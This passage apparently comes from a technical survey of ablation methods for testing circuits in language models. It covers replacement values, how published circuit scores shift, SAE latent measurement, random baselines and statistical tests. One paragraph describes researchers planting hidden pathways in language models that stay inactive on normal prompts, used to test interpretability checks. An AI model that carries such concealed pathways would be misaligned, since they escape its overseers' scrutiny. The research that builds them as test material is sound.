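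The replacement value also affects the scores of whole circuits. Li and Janson used a search algorithm to find circuits with low KL divergence from the full model. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had 62% less divergence than the best under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best under resampling. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit from the search had 29% less divergence than a circuit of the same size that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-made one had 84–85% less divergence than it did. Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuit probably contains the important components, and that the older methods made it score poorly by passing misleading values to the rest of the network.

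This argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is roughly right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test. The constants are also fitted to the task. A constant can't carry the information that this sentence is about Mary, but it can raise the model's scores for names in general, and a circuit search fits a constant for every component with an ablated connection. Optimal ablation measures how well the model *could* do without a component, which is the question Li and Janson pose. A component with a small optimal effect may still matter a lot to how the model normally works, if a well-chosen constant is a good substitute for it.

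Other interventions also commonly produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Suppose a pair of neurons normally takes values inside a circle of radius r. If one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), then combining the first neuron's value from one with the second neuron's value from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. This may be harmless if the network ignores the difference. But the unnatural values might activate a pathway that normal inputs never use, and researchers would then wrongly conclude that the network relies on it.

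Measuring how unusual the altered activations are does not reliably distinguish the two cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on the pathways. On a pronoun task, the distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour was worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a hidden pathway.

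Liu and Chen looked for the same problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where the search had to avoid the direction the model normally uses, about 30% did. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. They studied interventions meant to switch the model to a specific different answer, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary knock-out tests.

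### How far the scores of published circuits moved

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to ablate the circuit or its complement
- whether to remove information from a run on the original input, or restore it in a run on a corrupted one

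They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating heads. This leaves every head in the circuit with all of its connections, including those that the explanation omits. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted connections instead, the scores rose substantially. When the test also used the token positions that the explanation specifies, the median score was well over 100%, apparently because the unlisted connections had been reducing the logit difference. This version of the test matches the original hypothesis best, so its result is the most problematic for the circuit.

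Testing individual connections instead of whole components can also lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two tests on circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected connections. There is therefore no standard way to convert a component-level score into a connection-level one.

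The indirect object score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated the complement at every token position instead of following the positions in the explanation. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. Sentences in which the repeated name comes first scored higher than those in which it comes second.

The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. An average over so few sentences probably contains traces of particular names, so it pushes the model slightly toward wrong answers, as resampling does.

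The score also depends on whether you average the logit differences before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each sentence and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages, with a few sentences scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. Percentages get this large when the model's logit difference is close to zero, so a few sentences can dominate the average. Averaging the logit differences first avoids that problem but doesn't show how much the sentences differ.

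The docstring circuit's score was similarly sensitive. This circuit is part of a small attention-only model that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The researchers who found it specified connections and token positions, but tested it by resampling whole heads at all positions. Miller and colleagues found that a connection-level test gave a much better score with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting the circuit to the specified token positions lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the explanation leaves out. A different test could have made the original researchers much more or much less confident in their circuit.

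The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit it. An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and marked down three search algorithms that used resampling for failing to find it. When Miller and colleagues treated the resampling circuit as correct and ran all three algorithms on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

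### Averages and worst cases

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's, to find failures that an average score hides. They examined three published circuits: the indirect object circuit, the docstring circuit, and the "greater-than" circuit. The last is for prompts like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which the model should continue with a number above 94.

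For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, and measured the KL divergence between the model and the circuit on all one million pairs. Activations from the corrupted input replaced all activations outside the circuit.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean when the pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
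| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

These divergences are large. If the model were certain of a name, a KL divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%. The worst case for the indirect object circuit was the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

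The last column shows how much the results depend on the choice of corrupted inputs. The original studies paired sentences that differed only in the details under test, such as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ, because the explanation of the circuit gives neither a role. With the original pairing, the mean for the indirect object circuit falls to about a ninth. Some cases are still very poor, and the worst is about 15 standard deviations above that lower mean.

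They noticed that the indirect object circuit often failed when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this description, but the other four involve a basketball. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a typically female name and the names in the corrupted sentence are typically male, so information about gender from outside the circuit might explain the failures at least as well. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

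A maximum depends on how many inputs the researcher tries, so high percentiles are easier to compare between studies. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile.

### The token at which a latent is measured

With SAE latents, researchers must also choose the token at which to measure the effect. A latent may be active on a hundred tokens in a collection of text, and researchers usually ablate it where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this location depends on the dictionary being tested, because a different dictionary assigns different activations. A latent's importance can then seem to differ between two dictionaries simply because researchers measured it on different tokens.

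Noël trained six SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and six on activations from Gemma-3-1B. Within each group, the SAEs started from the same random values, so each latent began with the same direction in all six. They differed in a single training choice each, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. On average, two SAEs for the same model agreed on a latent's highest-activating token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Random picks from the tokens on which a latent was active would have agreed 3.5% of the time in Gemma-2-2B. Using sixteen times as much text lowered agreement from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma-3-1B, because there were more tokens to choose from.

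Noël then ablated each latent at several tokens and divided the variation in its effects by source. One source is the interaction between latent and dictionary, which is large when a latent matters a lot in one dictionary and little in another. The usual practice is to measure effects where each dictionary's own activations are highest. Measured that way, the interaction was 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. It fell to 0.0% and 2.4% at shared tokens, where the latent was active in all six dictionaries. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries therefore came from the choice of token. An earlier version of the paper used only the usual practice and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent, a conclusion Noël later withdrew.

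Only 55% and 35% of the latents had enough shared tokens for the comparison, although both sets of percentages above come from the same latents. Every dictionary also activated fairly strongly on the shared tokens, which might favour agreement. Noël tested this with a second selection rule that did not favour such tokens. The interaction stayed at 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, so part of the improvement in the smaller model depended on the selection rule. A figure of 0.0% means the interaction was too small to detect.

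The SAEs were small by current standards, but the disagreement about tokens also appears in Gemma Scope, a set of large SAEs released by Google. Noël matched similar latents across six of these SAEs. Any two SAEs agreed on the top token for 30–48% of matched latents, and agreement reached only about 60% even for near-identical latents.

Using a shared token makes dictionaries comparable, but a latent's effect still varies from token to token. In an early version of the experiment, differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the total variance. Position in the text and activation strength explained almost none of it. An importance score based on any single token therefore leaves out most of the variation.

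Noël also found that one comparison reversed when the measure accounted for the size of the intervention. Ablating a strongly active latent changes the residual stream more than ablating a weakly active one. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with similarly rare latents in an untrained, random one. Measured by raw KL divergence, the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. Dividing the divergence by the size of the change to the residual stream raised this ratio to about 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same 75 latents. The same problem arises whenever a random ablation disturbs the network by a different amount from the real one.

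Published work rarely gives enough detail to check for these problems. Noël examined five papers that ablate single latents. Four did not state the token position, and the fifth used one hand-picked token. None reported dividing the effect by the size of the intervention. Noël notes that some of the researchers may have controlled for these things without reporting it.

### Does each question have its own right ablation?

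Two ablations may give different scores because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for studying how GPT-2 determines both that a name should come next and which name it should be. They recommend mean ablation for studying only how the model picks the name once the context calls for one. They consider the choice of ablation part of the definition of the task, so in their view a difference between the two scores doesn't mean that either is wrong.

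This defence works for some of the choices. An explanation that specifies connections calls for a test of connections, and one that specifies token positions calls for a test at those positions. But it's hard to think of a question about GPT-2 that an average over seven sentences answers better than an average over a hundred, or one that calls for measuring a latent's effect at a token that depends on the dictionary. These choices add error to the score, which a researcher can reduce with a larger reference set or a shared token.

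The defence also requires researchers to state their question and interpret the score accordingly. In practice, papers report "faithfulness" under different ablations and readers compare the numbers. A researcher can also try several ablations and keep the one that gives the circuit the best score. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how this might happen without bad intent. In early experiments, patching in activations from other inputs made good scores substantially easier to get, so the researchers would have chosen patching if they had gone by the score alone. But the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection, and the researchers chose mean ablation, which gave more complete circuits.

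Mean ablation, the main method of Arora and colleagues, is now a common default. Other researchers report results from several methods side by side. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit that can score a circuit with zero, mean and position-specific mean ablation and show each result separately. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same set of heads with removal and two directions of patching, and reports how the measured effect changes.

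Such checks can also show which conclusions do not depend on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using zero, mean, resampled and noise replacements. The score was the chance that a method ranks a true backup head above a head that isn't one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. The paper's method, which ranks heads by their effect after other heads have been ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974. Its advantage was larger than the differences between replacements.

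*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to languages with little training data, used mean ablation in its main experiments and then repeated them with zero ablation. With zero ablation, a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" got the highest keep-only score in Llama-3B for several languages, ahead of the circuit itself. Knocking out those heads did much less damage than knocking out the circuit, so the high score may only mean that zeroing the remaining heads removed some interference. Someone relying only on keep-only scores with zero ablation would have picked the wrong heads.

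## How is an ablation compared with random ablations?

To find out how much of an ablation's effect comes merely from the number of components removed, researchers ablate random sets of the same size and check where the circuit's effect falls among the effects of those sets. The practice builds on earlier work on image and text classifiers, in which researchers removed units, attention weights or pixels at random.

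### Early random baselines

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* measured how robust whole networks are to random ablation. The researchers set units to zero one after another, in ten random orders, and tracked how accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Even among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best were more robust to random ablation than the five that generalised worst. The accuracy lost to random ablation therefore differs between networks, so researchers have to measure it in the model they are studying.

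*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* used random removal as a control. For each type of scene, the researchers removed the units whose loss most reduced accuracy on that type. Removing five of these units cut accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. Some gap was inevitable, though, because the researchers had selected the first group for its effect on accuracy.

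In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the attention weights in a text classifier show which words or sentences its decision depends on. They set the largest weight in a document to zero, rescaled the others, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Erasing the largest weight usually had the larger effect, but the difference was often tiny. In the model they describe in most detail, only the largest weight's erasure changed the predicted class in 8–12% of documents, depending on the dataset. Only the random weight's erasure changed it in about 1–3%, and neither erasure changed it in at least 84%.

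Serrano and Smith also erased weights from largest to smallest until the predicted class changed. This often took fewer steps than erasing them in random order. But erasing them in order of gradient, which estimates how sensitive the decision is to each weight, often took fewer still. A ranking can therefore beat a random one and still be a poor guide to which weights matter.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that rank pixels by importance to an image classifier. A common test was to blank out the top-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy fell. But accuracy might fall only because the classifier had never seen images with blanked-out pixels. To separate this effect from the loss of important pixels, Hooker and colleagues blanked out pixels in both the training and test images, then retrained the classifier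 from scratch. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

Blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in a standard set of photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the blanked-out images reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar images and not from lost information. Three common methods of ranking pixels had seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than a random ranking. Two other methods, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

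ROAR has its own weakness, which is that it scores a different network from the one that produced the rankings. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the ranking is.

To test a circuit, researchers keep the original network and ablate random sets of components in the same way as the circuit. They can't retrain the network, because the new one might solve the task with different components. Ablating random sets also causes unusual activations, so the comparison accounts for some of the damage unrelated to the task.

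### Measuring the distance from random

The basic procedure for a knock-out test has four steps:

1. Ablate the circuit and record the effect, such as the drop in logit difference.
2. Draw a random set with the same number of components.
3. Ablate it using the same kind of replacement value, the same inputs and the same measure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and see where the circuit's effect falls among the random ones.

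For a keep-only test, the researcher keeps each random set and ablates everything else. Trying every set is rarely feasible, because even the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form about 481 million sets of five. The random sets may also need to match the circuit in other ways, such as the layers they come from.

In the invented model from earlier, removing the circuit lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.1, a drop of 2.4. Suppose removing random sets of the same size causes an average drop of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The table shows three ways to compare the drops, and the results if the random average is 0.03 instead.

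| Statistic | Calculation | Random mean 0.3 | Random mean 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | real − random mean | 2.1 | 2.37 |
| Ratio | real / random mean | 8 | 80 |
| z-score | (real − random mean) / standard deviation | 5.25 | 5.9 |

The circuit does the same damage in both cases, and the random sets do little damage in either, yet the ratio is ten times larger in the second. The ratio is unstable whenever the random mean is close to zero. If random ablations slightly improve the score, the ratio becomes negative and has no useful meaning. The difference is safer to report because it barely changes between the two cases and keeps the units of the original measure.

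The z-score accounts for how much random sets vary, but it is easy to misread because the rarity of a given z-score depends on the distribution of effects. If random effects followed a normal distribution, a z-score of 5.25 or more would occur about once in 13 million draws. Ablation effects can be much more uneven, because most sets do little while a few include a component that the whole model depends on. For any distribution, at most 1 / (1 + z²) of random sets can match the circuit, which is 3.5% here.

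Researchers can avoid assumptions about the shape by counting. The circuit's percentile is the share of random sets with a smaller effect. The Monte Carlo p-value (the name refers to estimation by random sampling) is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as the circuit's. If the circuit were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 sets. Its chance of being among the top k + 1 would then be (k + 1) / (B + 1). If 3 of 1,000 random sets lowered the logit difference by 2.4 or more, the circuit would be at the 99.7th percentile, with p = 4 / 1,001, or about 0.004.

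Neither number measures the size of an effect. If every random set caused a drop between 0.29 and 0.30 and the circuit caused a drop of 0.31, then 1,000 draws would give p = 0.001 even though the difference hardly matters. A p-value is therefore most useful alongside the size of the difference.

### Why a few draws are not enough

With one random set, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/2, even if ablating the circuit does far more damage than ablating the random set. With five sets the minimum is 1/6, and it takes at least 19 to reach 0.05. A few sets also give a poor estimate of how much the damage varies across random ablations, especially if most of it comes from ablating a small number of components.

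In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. Setting five selected heads to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Setting five random heads to zero lowered it by an average of 5.99 points, with a standard deviation of 5.82. The difference between the two average drops is 34.6 points, their ratio is 6.8 and the z-score is 5.9.

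On a second test, of simple arithmetic, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 60.2 points, while ablating the random heads raised it by 0.93. The contrast is even larger, but the ratio would be about −65 because the two changes have opposite signs.

Bair and colleagues generally report averages over three random seeds, so the figures for random ablations probably come from three draws. Even if ablating the selected heads did more damage than ablating any of the three random sets, the p-value would be 0.25. But the difference is large, so the selected heads are still unlikely to be typical.

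Three draws would also usually miss the most damaging heads. Bair and colleagues found two heads in the second layer that were especially damaging to maths scores. Removing either one alone lowered the scores by an average of about 81 points across the two tests. Removing them also damaged many other abilities, so the researchers called these heads "universal" and left them out of the selected five.

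If the random sets come from all 1,024 heads, about 1% of them include at least one of these two and would probably do more damage than the selected heads. The chance of drawing at least one such set is 3% in three draws, 62% in 100, and close to 100% in 1,000. The selected heads might therefore be at about the 99th percentile of random sets, which is still high, but three draws are too few to distinguish this from being above all of them.

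Random ablations can also help find important heads. For the GSM8K result, Bair and colleagues ablated 100 random sets, each with about 2% of the model's heads, and recorded the model's accuracy each time. They then fitted a regression that treats the total drop in accuracy as a sum of contributions from individual heads and sets most of them to zero. In one comparison, ablating the five heads picked by the regression lowered accuracy by 48.4 points. Ablating the top five from a test of all 1,024 heads one at a time lowered it by 47.9 points. The 100 random runs could not also serve as the baseline, because each removed about 20 heads instead of five.

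### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the comparison into formal hypothesis tests. They treat a circuit as a set of connections, or edges. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit reaches the required size, so its edges form connected routes through the network.

In their notation, F is the gap between a circuit's performance and the model's, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit. C\* is the circuit under test, Cʳ is a random circuit and M is the whole model. The sufficiency test, a version of the keep-only test, starts from the null hypothesis

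P[F(M, C\*) < F(M, Cʳ)] < q\*.

The null hypothesis is that the probability of the circuit being more faithful than a random one is below some threshold q\*. Shi and colleagues set q\* to 0.9, drew 100 random circuits and used a 5% significance level. If the true probability were exactly 0.9, the circuit would win 90 of the 100 comparisons on average. It would win 95 or more 5.8% of the time and 96 or more 2.4% of the time, so it needs at least 96 wins to pass.

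The second test, partial necessity, applies the same idea to knocking out circuits. Its null hypothesis is

P[F(M, M without C\*) > F(M, M without Cʳ)] ≤ q\*.

To pass, the circuit must have a probability above 0.9 of doing more damage when removed than a random circuit would. "Partial" means that the model may keep some of its ability without the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied both tests to the indirect object, greater-than and docstring circuits, and to a circuit for induction in another small attention-only model. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test, which compares each circuit with the whole model on individual inputs. A circuit equivalent to the model should do better than the model on about half of the inputs.

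| Circuit | Size of the random circuits it beat in the sufficiency test | More damaging than random circuits from its complement? | More damaging than random circuits from the whole model? | Inputs on which it outperformed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Greater-than | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes | 7% |
| Induction | 30% of the model | Yes | Yes | 3% |
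| Docstring | 30% of the model | Yes | No | 10% |

All four circuits outperformed random circuits that covered much of the model, but none was equivalent to the model. Outperforming random circuits is a much weaker result than reproducing what the model does.

The sizes in the second column should also be read with care, because a large random circuit may contain the whole circuit under test and should then be about as faithful. Shi and colleagues therefore calculated how often this happens. If a circuit fully explains the behaviour, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit did, even though their sufficiency results looked similar.

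Ablating the docstring circuit did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from its complement, but not significantly more than ablating random circuits drawn from the whole model. Circuits drawn from the whole model can include some of the docstring circuit's edges. Shi and colleagues suggest that if every edge in a circuit is essential, removing a few may do as much harm as removing them all. The lack of a significant difference may therefore be due to overlap between the docstring circuit and the random circuits, which is hard to avoid in such a small model.

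They then made the random circuits larger to find the size at which removing one did more harm than removing the real circuit. For the indirect object and greater-than circuits, they found no such size, and even removing the whole model did less harm than removing the circuit.

Shi and colleagues got this strange result when they replaced activations with those from a sentence with different names or dates. Replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the other sentence, but replacing only the circuit's activations mixes the two sentences and can push the output further from the original. With zero ablation, by contrast, larger random circuits did steadily more harm relative to the real one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the size of a knock-out effect is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement values come from another input. A larger random set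 is also not always a tougher comparison.

They also used random edges to look for unnecessary parts of a circuit. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in performance. Repeating this thousands of times showed how much change to expect from an edge that presumably does nothing useful. An edge of the real circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes performance no more than that.

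The indirect object and greater-than circuits both contained such edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the first circuit's edges and about 50% of the second's with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit as a whole can therefore easily beat random circuits even if many of its edges do no better than random additions.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later used the sufficiency test with far fewer draws in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. They repeated the random sampling ten times and lowered q\* to 0.8. They reported that their indirect object and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits with up to around 60% of the model's nodes.

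If each repetition produced one random circuit of each size, ten repetitions are too few for a 5% significance level. A circuit that is more faithful than exactly 80% of random circuits would win all ten comparisons about 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Bringing that probability below 5% would take at least 14 wins out of 14, or 29 out of 29 for the threshold of 0.9 that Shi and colleagues used.

### A worked case in GPT-2 small

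Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, worked through a full comparison and checked each step for errors. Each prompt had four common words and a full stop, followed by the first three words again, and GPT-2 small had to supply the fourth. Huang made 200 such prompts, using half to select heads and holding out the other half.

The first problem was in the existing code that Huang was auditing. An attention block in GPT-2 joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, then multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its slice before this multiplication. The code zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, when each number in it could contain contributions from all 12 heads, so it did not remove any particular head.

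Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty code and the corrected code were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A random baseline would not have exposed the error, because the same code would also have ablated the random heads incorrectly. Huang instead wrote tests to confirm that the corrected code zeroes the intended slice and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

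Accuracy was also a poor measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so a large loss of confidence could leave accuracy unchanged. On addition problems, Huang's comparison task, the model got 0.0% right, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

Of the five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the prompts, three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.66. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets that replaced each selected head with a different head from the same layer.

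| Heads removed | Mean effect (nats) | Middle 90% of random sets | Difference from selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – | – | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.383 | 14 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.361 | 8 |

No random set of either kind reached 0.412, so both p-values are (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.001. Matching the layers nearly halves the ratio but barely changes the difference.

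These 2,000 random sets required no extra ablations. Huang had already measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads alone, and scored each random set by averaging the effects of its five heads. The full analysis took about 200 seconds on an Apple M5 processor with no graphics card. Because the scores are averages of five separate removals, they miss any effect that appears only when the heads are removed together.

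The low p-values were also almost guaranteed, because the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974). The top five heads from the first half were therefore bound to be near the top on the second half, and hardly any other set of five could score higher. The more informative findings are that the effects were large and reappeared on new prompts.

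Huang then tested whether the heads matter more for copying than for addition, by subtracting their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). Huang ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The selected heads still had larger effects on copying than random ones (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), whereas a real difference would normally become clearer with more data.

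In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the selected heads again beat both kinds of random set, but this time they also had a clearly larger effect on copying than on addition (p = 0.001). Huang used only zero ablation and one split of the prompts, so other choices might change some of these results.

### Checking the results more than once

Most p-values and confidence intervals assume that the researcher decided in advance how much data to collect. But a researcher may run 100 ablations, look at the result and then decide whether to run more. Stopping as soon as the result looks good produces too many false findings, because each look is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the significance threshold.

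*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a way to check results repeatedly without this problem. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the behaviour that a circuit recovers. The researcher then estimates the true average score from a limited number of runs.

If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a simple interval is the observed average plus or minus

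√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)],

where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. To allow checks at any time, Asiaee replaces δ with a smaller value that shrinks as n grows:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These values add up to δ over all possible n. The chance that *any* of the intervals misses the true average is therefore at most δ, however often the researcher checks the results. This protection makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 runs with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.070 instead of 0.030.

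A second method usually gives much narrower intervals. For each possible value of the true average, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value and wins or loses money depending on the observed scores. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The interval therefore excludes any value against which the gambler has reached 20 times the starting money. When the scores vary little, the method needs fewer of them to exclude wrong values.

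Asiaee tested both methods on circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on an altered sentence, restored the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. A 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. Asiaee limited each score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that exceeds the model's performance gets the same score as one that matches it.

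The framework also lets researchers look for failures as they go, by sampling more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. They then give those results less weight so that the average still describes the original set. This method is better for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In one test, it increased the number of runs needed to confirm a high score from 64 to 131.

Testing many components creates a similar problem, since some will look important by chance. Asiaee's simplest correction is to divide the threshold δ by the number of components tested. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this lowers a 5% threshold to about 0.035%. A Monte Carlo p-value needs at least 2,879 random sets to get that low.

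A precise estimate of a high score doesn't show that an explanation is better than a random one. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping a random half of the 512 units in one layer. The original and simplified networks gave the same answer in 95.4% of tests that swapped a few activations between images. The betting method needed only 249 runs to establish that the true figure was at least 90%.

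Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations by running both on the same inputs and interventions, then estimating the difference directly. In a harsher test that swapped about half the activations, a method that merged units disagreed with the original network 3.3 percentage points less often than random selection did. The betting method gave a margin of error of 1.6 points, small enough to establish a real advantage. On the same data, the simpler method gave a margin of error of 6.7 points, too large to rule out that random selection was just as good.

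## What should the random ablations be matched on?

Ablating the heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small did more damage than ablating random heads from the whole model, and also more than ablating random heads from the same layers. The first comparison tests whether the selected heads matter more than heads in general, and the second tests whether they matter more than other heads in those layers.

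A property that the real and random ablations share cannot explain the difference between their effects. Each matching rule therefore changes which properties might explain that difference, and so changes the question being tested.

| Matched on | Alternative explanation that the match rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing that many components of any kind would do the damage |
| Layer | Removing anything from those layers would do the damage |
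| Component type | One type, such as MLP blocks, matters more than another whatever the task |
| Activation frequency and strength | The random components were mostly inactive on the test inputs |
| Parameter size | The selected components have larger weights |
| Size of perturbation | Any equally large change at that point in the network would do the damage |

If the match is too loose, almost any choice of components looks good. For example, most SAE latents are inactive on any given token, so ablating a random set of latents usually does nothing, and any set of active latents will beat it.

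A match can also be too close. Suppose the Name Mover heads matter because they write names strongly into the residual stream. If a researcher picks random heads that write names equally strongly, the controls will be other Name Movers. The difference between the two ablations' effects will disappear even though the explanation is right.

### Matching latents and weights

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matched random SAE latents to the ablated ones on how often and how strongly they activate. The researchers pushed Llama-3.3-70B off course by adding a vector to its activations, and the model sometimes corrected itself partway through its answer. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched random latents raised it slightly, to 4.2%. With only three random sets, the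 p-value could not have been lower than 0.25.

Latents also have to be active in the run where the researcher ablates them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied whether models use the same latents when they answer a question directly and when they first write out their reasoning. They ablated the latents that were active in both cases and measured how far the probability of the direct answer fell. They then ablated equal numbers of latents from three control groups:

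- latents active in only one of the two cases
- latents active only in the direct answer
- latents active only in the direct answer, chosen so that removing them changed the residual stream by a similar amount

All three controls had effects close to zero, but the first is weak because some of its latents are active only after written reasoning. These latents have zero activation in the direct answer, so ablating them there changes nothing. The second control fixes this problem, and the third also accounts for the size of the change. However, ablating the same number of the most strongly active latents did slightly more damage than ablating the shared ones, so a researcher could have found an equally damaging set without looking at the written reasoning.

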